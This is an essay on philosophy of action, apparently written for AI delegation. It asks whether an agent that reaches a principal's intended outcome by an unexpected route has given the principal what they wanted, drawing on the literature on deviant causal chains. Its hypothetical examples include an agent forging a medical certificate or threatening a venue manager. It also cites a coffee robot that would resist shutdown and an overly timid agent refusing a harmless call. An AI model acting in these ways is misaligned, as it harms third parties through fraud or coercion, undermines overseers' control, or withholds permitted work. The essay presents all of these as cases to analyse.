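# Whether a principal's intention fixes the route to an outcome or only the outcome

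## The question: an intended result reached by another route

Delegation means having someone else bring about a result on one's behalf. The principal is the person or body that wants the result, and the agent is the person or AI system that acts for them. Principals tend to name the result and say little about how to reach it, so the agent may reach it by a route the principal never had in mind. Whether the principal then got what they intended is a practical question for anyone who delegates. It is also related to an old problem in the philosophy of action, which studies how the things people do differ from the things that merely happen to them.

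Philosophers in that field use the word "agent" for anyone who acts. Shepherd (2021) writes in *The Shape of Agency* that "the agent is the one that does things." Most of their examples involve one person acting for nobody else. In this report, "actor" means such a person, and an "agent" always has a principal.

### One refund, five routes

Take a principal who paid a 2,000-dollar deposit for a hall, has since called off the party, and writes to the agent: "Please get the venue deposit refunded." The agent can use the principal's email, phone and bank account. The principal expects an email to the venue. By Friday the 2,000 dollars are back in the principal's account, and they could have got there in any of these ways:

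- The agent emails the venue, and the venue pays.
- The agent phones the manager, who agrees to pay.
- The agent opens a payment dispute with the principal's bank, and the bank takes the money back from the venue.
- The agent forges a medical certificate, so that illness appears to have forced the cancellation, and sends it to the venue, which pays.
- The agent means to email the venue but uses a wrong address. The mailbox happens to belong to the venue's owner, who reads the message and pays.

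With the email, the principal plainly got what was intended. The phone call is nearly as clear a case. The principal had pictured an email, but it is hard to imagine a principal who would complain about the call.

With the bank dispute, the answer starts to depend on facts about the principal that were not in the request. A principal whose letters the venue had ignored for a month might be delighted, while one who hoped to book the same hall in the spring might be dismayed. The second principal might add that the venue never refunded anything, since the bank took the money.

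The forged certificate did get the venue to refund the deposit. But few principals would agree that this was what they had asked for, and they would now also have a fraud to answer for.

The misaddressed email is odd in a different way, because it worked only through a coincidence that made up for the agent's mistake. Nothing about the request was objectionable, since the agent made it honestly, by the expected medium, and it reached a person entitled to grant it. A principal who learned of this would probably be amused and keep the money, though they might check the address book before giving the agent another task.

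A route can trouble a principal because of what the agent did along the way, or because the agent succeeded by luck. Philosophers of action have mainly studied the second problem.

### Deviant causal chains

Philosophers came to this question through the causal theory of action, which holds that a movement counts as an intentional action because certain mental states, such as a belief and a desire, caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates the reasoning with Larry, who goes to Gus the barber wanting a haircut. Larry might also want a bottle of cream soda and believe that Gus can supply one. Either desire would make sense of the visit, so something else has to determine which one was his reason for going. According to the causal theorist, his reason was the desire that actually caused him to go.

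A desire or an intention can cause the outcome it is about in such a freakish way that the actor does not bring that outcome about intentionally. Philosophers call this process a deviant causal chain. Three cases have become standard.

Roderick Chisholm published a case of this kind in 1966. A man wants to kill his uncle and inherit a fortune. In the version in *Deviant causal chains and causal processes* (2005), this desire makes him so agitated that he can no longer control his driving. He hits and kills someone on foot, and the victim happens to be his uncle.

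Donald Davidson, the philosopher who did most to establish the causal theory, gave the example of a climber in a 1973 essay, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001). The climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought unnerves him so badly that his hold loosens, though he never chose to let go.

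The same essay includes an example that Davidson credits to Daniel Bennett. A gunman shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death.

In each story, a man wanted something to happen, and his wanting it helped cause it. Davidson says only that the pigs put it in doubt whether the gunman killed his victim intentionally. Keil is firmer in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*: "He wanted the victim's death, but he did not want this death." Either way, causation alone is not enough to make an outcome intentional. Davidson concluded that the chain must follow "the right sort of route" and despaired of spelling out which sort that is. Others have since proposed non-deviance conditions to separate outcomes that come about in the right way from freakish ones. These conditions require, for example, that events follow the actor's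 plan or that they would have varied with the actor's intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreed solution.

### Before the action and after it

The climber's case and the gunman's go wrong at different points. The climber's nervousness intervenes between his thought and the movement of his hands, before he has done anything. The gunman has already intentionally aimed and pulled the trigger when events depart from his plan. Philosophers call the climber's kind of deviance basic or primary, and the gunman's kind non-basic or secondary.

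The important distinction is whether a causal chain goes astray before or after the action begins. Davidson drew the line between internal and external chains, which suggests that the boundary is the actor's skin. Keil passes on a counterexample from Ralf Stoecker. A man with nausea injects himself with a substance that has no effect, but he is so clumsy with the needle that the pain makes him vomit, and the vomiting cures him. The chain goes astray inside his body but after he has begun to act, so his case belongs with the gunman's.

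Chisholm's nephew is harder to classify. Keil groups him with the gunman because he was driving intentionally. But he was not driving in order to kill anyone, and in the retelling above, agitation makes him lose control of the car, much as it loosens the climber's grip. He had taken no step towards the killing when it happened. Bernstein, in *Deviant Causation and the Law*, describes a similar case, in which a woman on her way to buy a hatchet for a murder accidentally runs over the intended victim. Bernstein thinks she had only begun to prepare.

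Delegation mostly raises the gunman's kind of problem. A principal acts by making a request, usually intentionally. What the agent then does follows from that request, just as what the bullet and the pigs do follows from pulling the trigger. The climber's kind would arise if a principal were so nervous about asking for the money that their thumb slipped and sent the half-written message, which is possible but too unusual to need a policy.

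Davidson thought the climber's case insurmountable and left open whether philosophers could deal with the gunman's. Keil argues the reverse, that downstream deviance like the gunman's is the harder problem. For the climber, one can at least hope to find some fault in the path from brain to muscle. With the gunman there is no fault to find, because his reasoning was in order, his finger moved as he intended, and the frightened pigs behaved normally. The misaddressed email is similar, because the mail system delivered the message to exactly the address the agent had typed.

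The error there was in the agent's belief about whose address it was. Keil notes that in some deviant cases of this kind, every link in the causal chain works normally, and the actor reaches the goal only because of a false assumption, such as mistaking one person for another. Alfred Mele calls this tertiary waywardness. A success can therefore be pure luck even when a link-by-link inspection of the causal process finds nothing unusual.

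Bernstein offers another way to sort these chains, by how closely the actual process resembles the planned one. In one of her cases, an assassin shoots and misses, and the noise wakes a second assassin, whom a different agency has sent after the same victim. The second assassin shoots the victim dead, much as the first had planned to, whereas the stampede is nothing like the plan. Bernstein still holds that the first assassin should answer only for an attempt, so resemblance does not make the killing his. Resemblance is also a poor guide in the refund case. A principal would object to the forged certificate, even though it reaches the venue by the expected route, attached to an emailed request for the money. The same principal would accept the phone call, which departs from that route in every physical respect.

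### Two questions

Of the four unexpected routes to the refund, only the misaddressed email is a deviant chain relative to the agent's own intention. Keil distinguishes three things that can happen when something unforeseen gets in the way of a plan. The actor may fail, may notice the obstacle and reach the goal by a changed plan, or may reach the goal without adjusting, even though the plan has broken down. Only the last is deviance. Suppose the venue's mailbox is full. An agent who gives up has failed, and an agent who phones instead has adjusted. An agent who turns to the bank or to forgery has also adjusted, because the agent chose that route and carried it through. These three routes depart from the principal's expectation, not from the agent's intention.

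Whether somebody brought the outcome about intentionally is easy to confuse with whether the person who wanted the outcome got what they wanted. Someone acting alone rarely needs to separate these questions, since the same person wants the outcome and acts to produce it. When a principal delegates, the agent does the acting, and the principal can fail to get what they wanted no matter how deliberately the agent acts.

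*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a formal test for what an AI agent intended. Roughly, an agent intended to cause an outcome by its action if some alternative action would have been just as good for it, had that alternative been guaranteed to cause the outcome too. In the paper's example, a robot surgeon's patient dies in an operation. The robot did not intend the death, because withholding surgery would not have been just as good for it even if the patient had been guaranteed to die that way too. The agent that forged the certificate did intend the refund, because sending no certificate would have served it equally well if the refund had been guaranteed anyway. By the same account, an agent also intends the intermediate outcomes that are useful for its goal, which here include the venue being deceived. The forger therefore brought about the refund intentionally, but this does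 not help show that the principal got what they wanted.

How to decide that is disputed. *Direction of Fit* (Kissine, 2007) contrasts desires with intentions. If I want a glass of water, my desire is satisfied when I get one, whatever the cause. If I intend to lift my arm and someone hoists it with a rope, my intention is not satisfied, because it did not cause my arm to rise. On that view, all five routes, including forgery, satisfy the desire of a principal who simply wanted the refund.

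Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, deny that a desire to do something is satisfied by every way of doing it. In their example, Millie is eating a cookie and wants to drink milk, but the only milk in the refrigerator is spoiled, and she leaves it there. They argue that people are disposed to do what they believe will satisfy their desires, so if any drinking of milk would satisfy Millie's desire, she would be disposed to drink the spoiled milk. Since she is not, only some ways of drinking milk satisfy her desire. "I want to drink milk" is still true of her, and she need not take it back when someone points out that she wants fresh milk.

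The argument extends fairly easily to the refund. Many principals would sooner lose 2,000 dollars than forge a certificate, so on this argument a refund obtained by forgery does not satisfy their desire for a refund. One might reply that it does, and that a separate, stronger desire to stay honest or out of court holds them back. Grant and Phillips-Brown think their argument survives even if the link between desire and disposition holds only other things being equal. Both sides may be partly right. *Desire and Satisfaction* (Shaw 2020) argues that there are several concepts of desire satisfaction, and if so, the forger's principal could have got what they wanted in one sense but not in another.

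Philosophers developed the non-deviance conditions to answer the question about intentional action. A principal looking at a bank balance and an account of how the money got there is usually asking the other question, so a condition that works well for the gunman may be no use to them. Luck still matters to the principal because they will want to give the agent more tasks. If the agent reached the owner only because it was wrong about an address, that success doesn't make it any more likely to succeed next time. But luck is only one of several considerations, and the forger's success didn't depend on it.

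An agent choosing a route in advance needs a standard, and there are three main candidates. Under the plan standard, the agent should follow the principal's plan. Under the reasonable-route standard, the agent may take any route that a reasonable reading of the instruction and its purpose allows. Under the endorsement standard, the agent should take only a route that the principal would endorse if someone described it to them.

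## What an intention says about means

Under any of the three standards, an agent needs some knowledge of what the principal intended. It cannot follow a plan without knowing what the plan contains. It would also struggle to read an instruction reasonably, or to guess what the principal would endorse, with no idea of what they had in mind.

An intention can take four forms with respect to means. A principal who wants a deposit back may intend to get it by email, which specifies a means. They may intend to get it without involving the bank, which rules a means out. They may intend to get it by email or phone, whichever is quicker, which allows a range of means. Or they may just intend to get it back, without having thought about how.

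The wording of a request is imperfect evidence of whether the person intends a particular means or only the outcome. "Please email the venue and get the deposit refunded" names a means, but many people would write it only because email came to mind first, and would be just as happy with a phone call. "Please get the venue deposit refunded" names no means, but the person who wrote it might be appalled to learn that the agent had gone to the bank instead of the venue.

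### Plans with parts missing

Intentions commonly leave the means open. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman gives the example of his intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. When he forms it, he has not decided when to leave his hotel or how to get to the airport. He has already arranged to meet an old friend that afternoon, which rules out taking an afternoon limousine. He then chooses between a cab and a bus after the meeting by weighing speed and convenience against cost.

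Bratman calls plans of this kind partial, and he thinks a rational planner must meet two demands in completing them. The plans must be consistent with one another and with the planner's beliefs. They must also be means-end coherent, which requires the planner to add sub-plans at least as extensive as they believe is necessary at that point. Bratman can leave the trip to the airport undecided on Wednesday, but he has to settle it by Sunday evening.

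Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned this account into a design for artificial agents. They call a plan structurally partial when it settles an end and leaves the means for later. Someone may decide to pick up a book at the bookstore before deciding what route to take or whether to pay with Visa or MasterCard. They argue that agents should plan this way because their time to reason and knowledge of the future are limited, and details worked out far in advance often go to waste. Leaving the means open also avoids needless conflicts. A plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to pay cash for the book, but not necessarily with a plan to buy it.

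In their design, one component proposes means to ends the agent has already adopted. A "compatibility filter" then discards proposals that clash with the agent's existing plans, and another component weighs the rest.

On this account, a principal with no view about means is an ordinary planner who has stopped planning at a sensible point. Delegation also gives them a reason not to plan any further. Bratman must eventually choose a cab or a bus, or he will miss his flight, but a principal who has asked a capable agent to handle a refund has already chosen the agent as a means and may never need to think about the matter again.

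In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish open from closed delegation. In open delegation, the client asks for a result and the contractor works out how to produce it. In closed delegation, the client specifies the task completely and expects the contractor only to execute it. They think delegation to an autonomous agent is always open to some degree, since the agent must at least monitor and adapt its own actions. It often has to be more open than that, because the client lacks the local, up-to-date knowledge that a full specification would need.

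Bratman fills in his plan with the help of his other plans. He rules out the limousine because he knows about the old friend, and he chooses between cab and bus by his own preferences. But an agent filling in somebody else's plan may know little beyond the request. The principal who hopes to book the same hall in the spring has never formed an intention about bank disputes. If they were handling the refund themselves, they would reject a dispute because it would spoil their chances of the booking, but an agent that doesn't know about the booking has no such reason to reject it.

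Bratman and colleagues call a filter "leaky" if it lets through options that clash with existing plans, and "clogged" if it blocks options that don't. They are describing shortcuts in a single agent's reasoning, but the terms also fit an agent that knows only some of its principal's plans. Such an agent may let the bank dispute through and, if it becomes timid as a result, may also refuse to make a harmless phone call. Falcone and Castelfranchi acknowledge that the more an agent solves problems for itself, the more likely the client is to get something other than what they expected.

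An agent can infer from a gap in the principal's plan that the principal has not chosen a means, but not that any means is acceptable.

### Unwanted ways of getting what one intends

If Davidson is right, longer instructions cannot rule out every unwanted route to an outcome. In a 1985 reply to critics that Keil quotes, he wrote that even a highly detailed intention could be fulfilled in "endless ways" that the person neither wants nor intends.

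Suppose the principal asks the agent to email the manager by Wednesday and politely request the refund. The agent can follow these instructions and still attach a forged medical certificate. If the principal forbids attachments, the agent can lie about an illness in the email itself. If the principal also forbids lies, the agent can make a veiled threat by mentioning, truthfully and politely, that it knows what the manager did at last year's staff party.

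Keil explains the problem by saying that the world is denser than anyone's representation of it. People intend actions of a certain type, under a certain description, and any particular action has countless features that the description leaves out. He compares plans with fiction, where literary theorists speak of "spots of indeterminacy." If Flaubert doesn't tell us whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, the question has no answer, whereas a real woman either has one or doesn't. A plan has similar blanks, but when somebody carries it out, something has to happen at each point the planner left blank.

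This is why an unforeseen route often contradicts nothing in the plan. The gunman had not noticed the wild pigs, so he had formed no intention to leave them undisturbed. He relied on things going smoothly, but he had not listed the ways they might go wrong. Keil concludes that the stampede clashes with no particular element of the plan. It filled in a detail the plan had left open, as a well-aimed bullet would have done.

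Keil considers a version of the objection that the gunman planned for the bullet to kill the victim. In this version, the gunman has explicitly decided to kill his victim with a shot to the head, and has seen the pigs and dismissed the risk. Keil agrees that the stampede contradicts that intention, but says the case is then an ordinary failure and not a deviant chain, since the gunman intended a death by shooting and the victim didn't die that way.

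That reply is only partly convincing. Almost anyone who aims a rifle at a person expects the bullet to matter, even if they never put this into words, so the original gunman's plan probably specified more than Keil's reply allows. His view is more plausible for delegation, where the principal may have pictured only getting the money back. His distinction is also useful there. A refund obtained by phone leaves the principal's intention unfulfilled if email was part of it, even though the principal has the money; otherwise, the call just supplies a detail the intention left open.

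A principal doesn't necessarily accept every means their plan fails to exclude, because an intention can rule out a means that nobody considered. In an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, someone tells him to show the children a game. He teaches them to gamble with dice, and the other person protests, "I didn't mean that sort of game." Wittgenstein asks whether the person must have had the exclusion of dice in mind when they gave the order, and he evidently expects the answer no. The protest can be honest even if the person had never thought about dice.

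Recanati (2002), in *The Limits of Expressibility*, discusses a similar example from the philosopher John Searle. A customer in a restaurant orders a steak with fried potatoes. If the waiter brings a steak encased in concrete, he has not carried out the order, although the customer said nothing about concrete. Searle's explanation is that we understand any utterance against unstated background assumptions. Recanati stresses that nobody could state them all, because there are indefinitely many and each clause added to make one explicit would depend on further assumptions. A point like Davidson's about intentions therefore holds for instructions too.

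Keil's claim and Wittgenstein's are compatible if something outside the plan can rule out a route. A principal's honesty and fear of prosecution both rule out the forged certificate, but neither is a step in a plan for recovering a deposit. The hoped-for spring booking rules out the bank dispute, and it isn't a step in the plan either. An agent that checked its route only against the principal's plan for the refund would find no objection to the forged certificate or the bank dispute.

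### Accepting any route

If unwanted routes are a problem because people care how things come about, someone who didn't care wouldn't have the problem. Keil tests this with the example of a person who has decided to die and, to be sure of it, prepares four ways of dying at once. They interfere with one another, none of them kills her, and she dies of pneumonia three days later.

Keil answers "Yes and no" to the question of whether she has achieved her aim. She has if she intended to die no matter how, but not if she intended to die in one of the four ways she had prepared. He leans towards thinking that she would have accepted the outcome, because such thorough preparation shows that her weariness with life clearly outweighed her preference for any particular way of dying.

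An intention can cover several ways of reaching a goal, and there is some dispute about how to describe people who pursue one goal by several plans. The philosopher Richard Holton has argued that a person can rationally adopt two competing plans for the same end, and that they then have a partial intention towards each. (Holton's "partial" describes the intention, whereas Bratman uses the word for a plan's missing details.) Archer, in *Do We Need Partial Intentions?*, replies that the traditional account, which has only all-out intentions, can already handle such cases. The simplest way to describe a principal's intention is often as a single all-out intention with an "or" in it, such as to get the deposit back by email or by phone.

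Keil describes "stoic" intentions, which aim at a state of affairs and accept any incident that helps to bring it about, but he thinks that presumably no one has them. If someone did, no causal chain that led to their goal could be deviant. He objects that the interfering event in a deviant chain is unforeseen and perhaps unforeseeable, so the person cannot have included it in their intention. Saying "So be it" afterwards only hides the fact that they never intended what happened. In a causal theory of action, only attitudes the person already had can have caused the action, so a later change of attitude comes too late. Finally, he thinks stoic intentions would "blur the distinction between things we do and things that happen to us."

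Now take a principal who writes, "Get the deposit back. I don't care how." Does this principal have a stoic intention?

Keil's point about foresight doesn't show otherwise, because an intention can cover things the person has never thought of, as long as they fall under a general description. Someone who intends to borrow any novel the library has in stock could fulfil that intention by borrowing one they had never heard of. In the same way, an intention to recover the deposit by any route could cover an unforeseen route. This principal also isn't making up an attitude after the event, since they wrote "I don't care how" before the agent did anything.

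The worry about the difference between things we do and things that happen to us is more serious, but it concerns intentional action. The woman in Keil's example does not seem to have intentionally brought about her death from pneumonia, however little she cared how she died, because not caring how one succeeds doesn't make a lucky success deliberate. But a principal need not claim to have done anything. If the misaddressed email brings in the money, a principal who really didn't care how it came has what they wanted, though they got it by luck. Keil says that no one can name an end state that, once reached, would oblige them both to be content with what had happened and to admit having brought it about intentionally. This runs two matters together, because a principal can be content with an outcome without admitting to having brought it about intentionally.

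Keil's arguments therefore leave room for a principal who would accept any route, but such principals are probably rare. Few people who say "I don't care how" would agree that they meant to include a forged certificate, a threat against the manager's children, or a lawsuit that costs 5,000 dollars and recovers 2,000. The remark has background assumptions, like any other. A customer who tells the waiter that they don't care how the chef cooks the steak has not agreed to have it encased in concrete. People who say such things usually mean that they don't mind the differences that seem relevant at the time, such as whether the agent writes or calls, or speaks to the manager or the owner.

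Indifference to means can be unlimited or limited. A person with unlimited indifference accepts any route that leads to the outcome. A person with limited indifference accepts any route within a range, most of which they leave unstated. Keil's stoic intentions would require unlimited indifference, but "I don't care how" nearly always expresses the limited kind. Even the woman in his example may not have been a true stoic. Keil's evidence is that her wish to die outweighed her preferences about the manner, but a strong enough preference could have outweighed that wish. One may doubt that she would have said "So be it" if her preparations had also killed a passer-by.

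The range need not have a sharp boundary. Wittgenstein imagines standing with someone in a city square and saying, "Stand roughly there," perhaps while pointing. He draws no boundary, but the instruction still works. The other person would clearly obey it by standing near the spot and clearly disobey it by going home, though at some places in between neither of them could say whether it had been obeyed. A principal may likewise be unable to say whether a bank dispute falls within their range, because they have never drawn a line there.

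Keil offers a way to find some of the limits. In a case he takes from the philosopher Carl Ginet, a footballer shoots hard at the goal and the goalkeeper touches the ball, but it still goes in. The footballer scored intentionally because, within limits, he did not care what exact path the ball took. To locate those limits, Keil borrows a test from the philosopher of action Christoph Lumer, which is whether the person would have acted the same way or changed their plan if they had known about the complication beforehand. The footballer would presumably have taken the same shot.

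Lumer's test works well for principals. A principal who had known that the agent would phone the venue would still have made the request, but one who had known about the certificate would have forbidden it or found another agent. The test works less well for the gunman. If he cared only about the death, he might well have fired even after being told that his bullet would miss but the pigs would kill the victim. The test would then count the killing as intentional, the verdict Keil wanted to avoid. It seems to identify what a person would have accepted, which is closer to what a principal needs to know than to what a theory of intentional action requires.

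### When the principal names a means

A principal who writes "Please email the venue and get the deposit refunded" may want the email for its own sake, or only because it should produce the refund. *The Reasons that Agents Act*, a formal paper on AI agents by Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, provides a way to tell these apart. It gives a precise version of the test under which the robot surgeon did not intend its patient's death. The paper represents a decision in a structural causal influence model, which is a diagram of chance events, a decision and the resulting utilities, together with functions that specify how each chance event and utility depends on its inputs. A policy is a rule for making the decision, and a setting is one way the background chances might turn out.

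Suppose someone follows policy $\pi$, and let $O$ be a set of variables in the model, such as whether the refund arrives. By the definition, this person intentionally causes the outcomes of $O$ in a setting $e$ if there is a set of variables $Y$ that includes $O$, and an alternative policy $\hat{\pi}$ that they could have followed, such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{U} U\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\Big[\sum_{U} U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\Big]$$

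The left side is the total utility the person expects from $\pi$. The right side is what they would expect from $\hat{\pi}$ if the variables in $Y$ were guaranteed to come out as they would have under $\pi$. That guarantee holds only in the settings listed in $W$, and $e$ must be among the settings listed for $O$. The condition is that guaranteeing the outcomes would make some other policy at least as good as $\pi$.

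The definition also requires that no smaller choice of $Y$ or $W$ satisfy the inequality, which excludes side effects. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were guaranteed the money, he would have no reason to start the fire. Guaranteeing the destruction of the car as well would make no difference, so he did not intend to destroy it.

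To apply this to the refund, suppose the principal sends the email personally. Say that the refund is worth 2,000 to them, the bother of sending the email takes 5 off that, and the email is sure to work. Sending it is then worth 1,995. Doing nothing would ordinarily be worth 0, but with the refund guaranteed it is worth 2,000. Since that is more than sending the email is worth, the principal intends the refund.

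They also intend the venue to read the request, since doing nothing would again be worth 2,000 if the venue were sure to read it anyway. In another example from Ward and colleagues, a robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, operate the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee arrives.

The definition counts both means and ends as intended, but the comparison behind it can separate them. Suppose the refund is guaranteed whether or not the principal sends the email. The principal just described would not send it, and so wants the email only for its result. Another principal also places a value of 50 on apologising to the manager in writing. For this principal, sending the email is worth 2,045, while doing nothing with the refund guaranteed is still worth only 2,000. The inequality fails, so the refund alone does not explain why this principal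 wants to send the email. If an agent gets the money back with a phone call, it will have left out the written apology, which the principal also wanted.

This comparison cannot distinguish limited from unlimited indifference to means. The model stipulates the outcome, so the refund arrives without any forged certificate or bank dispute. Suppose a forgery had a disutility of 10,000 for the principal because of the risk and shame. None of the figures above would change, because they compare sending an email with doing nothing. The test can establish that a principal wants the email only as a means, but that principal may still object to most of the alternatives.

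In the paper's behavioural version of the test, the experimenter changes the circumstances to guarantee an outcome and observes whether the agent behaves differently. Ward and colleagues tried it on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, by telling it to make a user say "banana." GPT-4 hinted at the fruit until the user said the word, and it kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead, as one would expect if it intended to elicit "banana."

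In another trial, GPT-4 translated a French text on making an explosive, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. On a naive reading of the test, GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues leave open whether that is right, since the added sentence may have alerted GPT-4 to what it was translating. A question to a principal can likewise affect the answer by raising a new concern. Someone who is told that the refund is coming whatever they do, and is then asked whether they still want the email sent, may start to wonder who is paying the refund.

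The definition deals with one of the standard cases of deviant chains, but it does not solve the general problem. In Ward and colleagues' version of Chisholm's nephew case, Louis runs over a pedestrian without believing that the pedestrian is his uncle. In his own model of the situation, running over the pedestrian does not cause his uncle's death, so he does not intend to kill his uncle that way. Ward and colleagues also prove, more generally, that if someone intentionally causes an outcome in their sense, the person's decision is a cause of that outcome in the person's own model. This excludes effects that the person could not have foreseen.

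The gunman, however, did foresee the death, though not the pigs' part in it. In his model, firing the rifle causes the victim to die, and if the death had been guaranteed he would have been just as well off not firing. Under the definition, he therefore intended to cause the death. That is correct, but it would be equally correct if the bullet had hit. Similarly, the agent sending the email intends the refund whether or not the address is right. Ward and colleagues do not claim that their definition separates these cases. They define the intention with which someone acts, as distinct from intentional action, and accept that whether someone had an intention should not depend on whether it succeeded. To rule out the route through the pigs, one has to compare what happened after the shot with what the gunman had in mind when he fired.

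## Following the plan: Searle, and Mele and Moser

The gunman planned to kill his victim by shooting, but caused the death through a stampede instead. An obvious way to explain why the killing was not intentional is to compare what happened with what he had planned. Several philosophers have proposed non-deviance conditions based on this comparison, as is the plan standard for agents.

Jerome Shaffer offered a simple version in 1968. He argued that where an end requires some means, a person brings about the end intentionally only if they also bring about the means intentionally. Keil reports that Shaffer was answering Chisholm's case of the nephew, who killed his uncle by running him over. Under Shaffer's condition, the nephew did not kill his uncle intentionally, because he did not run him over intentionally.

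The condition is harder to apply to the gunman because it is unclear what his means was. If it was firing the rifle, he did that intentionally, and the condition wrongly counts the killing as intentional. If it was startling the pigs, he did not do that intentionally, and the condition gives the right answer. But the stampede is only one of many events between the trigger and the death, and even in an ordinary shooting there are such events that the killer usually does not bring about intentionally, such as the ignition of the cartridge's primer.

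Keil's own objection is that taking the right steps may not be enough, because the actor must also rely on the causal chains they set off to run as expected. Shaffer's proposal therefore needs to include in the plan what the actor relies on as well as what the actor does. The gunman's plan would then be to aim and fire, relying on the bullet to go roughly where he pointed the rifle.

### Continuous efficacy and planned regularity

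In *Intentionality*, Searle (1983) proposed two conditions to exclude deviant chains. One is "continuous efficacy of intentional content," which requires that the content of an intention, meaning what the person intends to do, keep shaping events for as long as the action lasts. In the climber's case, the content stops shaping events almost at once, because once he is nervous, the nervousness alone loosens his hands.

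The other condition, planned regularity, is roughly that the outcome has to come about in a regular way that conforms reasonably well to the plan. A marksman who bounces a bullet off a wall into his target can satisfy this condition if he planned the bounce. The gunman doesn't satisfy it, because he had no plan involving pigs.

Keil objects to the demand for continuous efficacy because the gunman can do nothing more to make his intention effective once the bullet has left the rifle. On a more charitable reading, Searle requires only that the actor keep control of what follows from their movements. Keil replies that a causal theory of action cannot rely on the idea of control, since it is meant to explain action by ordinary causes and effects. He adds that the condition is too strong in any case, because "[h]ardly anything happens exactly according to our intentions and plans."

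The point about the bullet is the weakest of these objections. The gunman doesn't need to steer the bullet in flight, because he directed it when he aimed. Someone who posts a letter can't control it once it is in the box, but the address they wrote still determines where it goes. Likewise, when a shot goes well, the shooter's intention explains where he pointed the rifle, and that explains where the bullet lands. The gunman's aim explains why his bullet missed, but not why the pigs ran towards the victim.

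The objection about control matters only to someone trying to define action without mentioning control. A principal who wants to know whether an agent handled a refund properly is not trying to do that.

The remaining problem is the mismatch between plans and events. The best reply is that planned regularity, on any sensible reading, allows some mismatch. Keil allows some too, since he agrees that the footballer scored intentionally even though the goalkeeper touched the ball. But if a condition allows departures from the plan, someone has to decide which are too large.

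Keil leaves that decision to the actor, after the event. He proposes that a causal chain is deviant when it departs from the course of events that would have matched the actor's intention, as specified in retrospect. After the stampede, the gunman can say that he did not kill the victim intentionally, because the pigs intruded. Keil insists that the gunman is then making his old intention more specific, not replacing it with a new one.

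Keil denies that the gunman could then say anything he liked, since his state of mind when he fired already fixed what he would have said if someone who knew the future had asked him about the pigs. That may be true, but nobody else can check what he would have said. Bernstein points out that a defendant could easily claim never to have intended the death to happen in that particular way, and she doubts that courts could evaluate such claims.

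### Mele and Moser's analysis

Alfred Mele and Paul Moser published a more elaborate account in 1994, which Shepherd still considers the most detailed and convincing analysis of intentional action, though he goes on to revise it. On their account, a person does something intentionally at a given time if and only if four conditions hold:

1. The person does it, and their doing it is an action.
2. The person suitably follows a plan that forms part of their intention, so that the plan guides them.
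3. Either the process by which they do it does not differ significantly from the one that their evidence at the time makes highly probable, or they show a suitably reliable skill in doing it that way.
4. Their route is a suitably reliable means of succeeding in the circumstances, and its reliability depends in the right way on their own control over whether they succeed.

The requirement that there be an action rules out the climber's case, because he did nothing when his hold loosened. But it presupposes the notion of action, which Shepherd wants to avoid. He begins with behaviour, a category broad enough to include a nervous twitch, and tries to explain which behaviour amounts to intentional action.

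Mele and Moser also leave open what it is to follow a plan. Shepherd suggests that a person follows a plan when they exercise control in making their behaviour approximate it closely enough. In his example, LeBron plans to fly from Cleveland to Los Angeles, but he sends his driver to the wrong airport and boards the wrong plane, which strong winds then blow to Los Angeles. He reaches his destination, but it would be odd to say that he went there intentionally. LeBron himself strayed from his plan, whereas the gunman aimed and fired just as he had planned, so a requirement to follow one's plan may not be enough to exclude the gunman's case.

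The comparison with the person's evidence is useful here. Mele and Moser illustrate it with Ann, who hands out admission slips at an orchestra hall. She gives men blue slips from her left pocket and women red slips from her right pocket. She always wears white gloves, and is so practised that she doesn't look at the slips. One evening she takes a slip from her left pocket and gives it to a man called Harry. Nobody knows that it is a piece of white litmus paper that turns blue when a human hand touches it. Harry's hand turns it blue, so he has the correct slip.

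Judged only by its steps, Ann's plan went perfectly. She reached into the correct pocket and gave Harry what she found there, and he ended up with a blue slip. Mele and Moser find fault with the mismatch between her route and her evidence about it. Her evidence indicated that the slip was blue before Harry touched it, but it turned blue because he touched it. Her skill does not make up for this, because it is a skill at taking blue slips from the correct pocket, and the slip was not yet blue when she took it.

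Comparing events with the agent's evidence partly answers Keil's complaint that plans are too sketchy to compare with events. Ann had probably never thought about whether her slips might change colour, but her evidence supported the assumption that they would not, so the litmus paper could still depart from what her evidence supported. Evidence can also make a general kind of process probable without settling the details. The footballer has good evidence that a hard, well-aimed shot will go in, and he needs none about the ball's exact path.

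Shepherd would drop the separate requirement about evidence. He thinks misleading evidence matters because it gives people bad plans, which succeed less often. His own account therefore requires a good plan, one that reliably leads to the intended kind of action if the person follows it. This works well for an agent with a wrong entry in its address book, since most messages to wrong addresses achieve nothing, but less well for Ann. The litmus paper would have turned blue for any man in the queue, so her plan could hardly have failed that evening. It counts as a bad plan only if we consider other evenings, when the stray slip is ordinary white paper.

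Mele and Moser count a route as reliable enough if a forecaster could reasonably predict success from the person's evidence, minus anything false, and knowledge of how skilled the person is. They also require that the person have control, to exclude a winning throw of fair dice at favourable odds, which Shepherd would include.

### How large a departure is significant

The gunman and Ann both succeeded by a process that differed from the expected one, but so did the footballer. Mele and Moser exclude only significant differences, so they need some way of telling which differences are significant.

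Bernstein names the two ends of the scale. She calls a deviant chain process-similar if it contains much the same sort of causal process as the actor planned, as in her case of the two assassins, and process-divergent if it contains a very different sort, such as a stampede. She draws a parallel distinction for outcomes. Suppose Jane is gradually adding a slow poison to Jacintha's toothpaste, and Jacintha chokes to death on the toothpaste. Jacintha dies, as Jane wanted, but it is a different sort of death from the one Jane planned.

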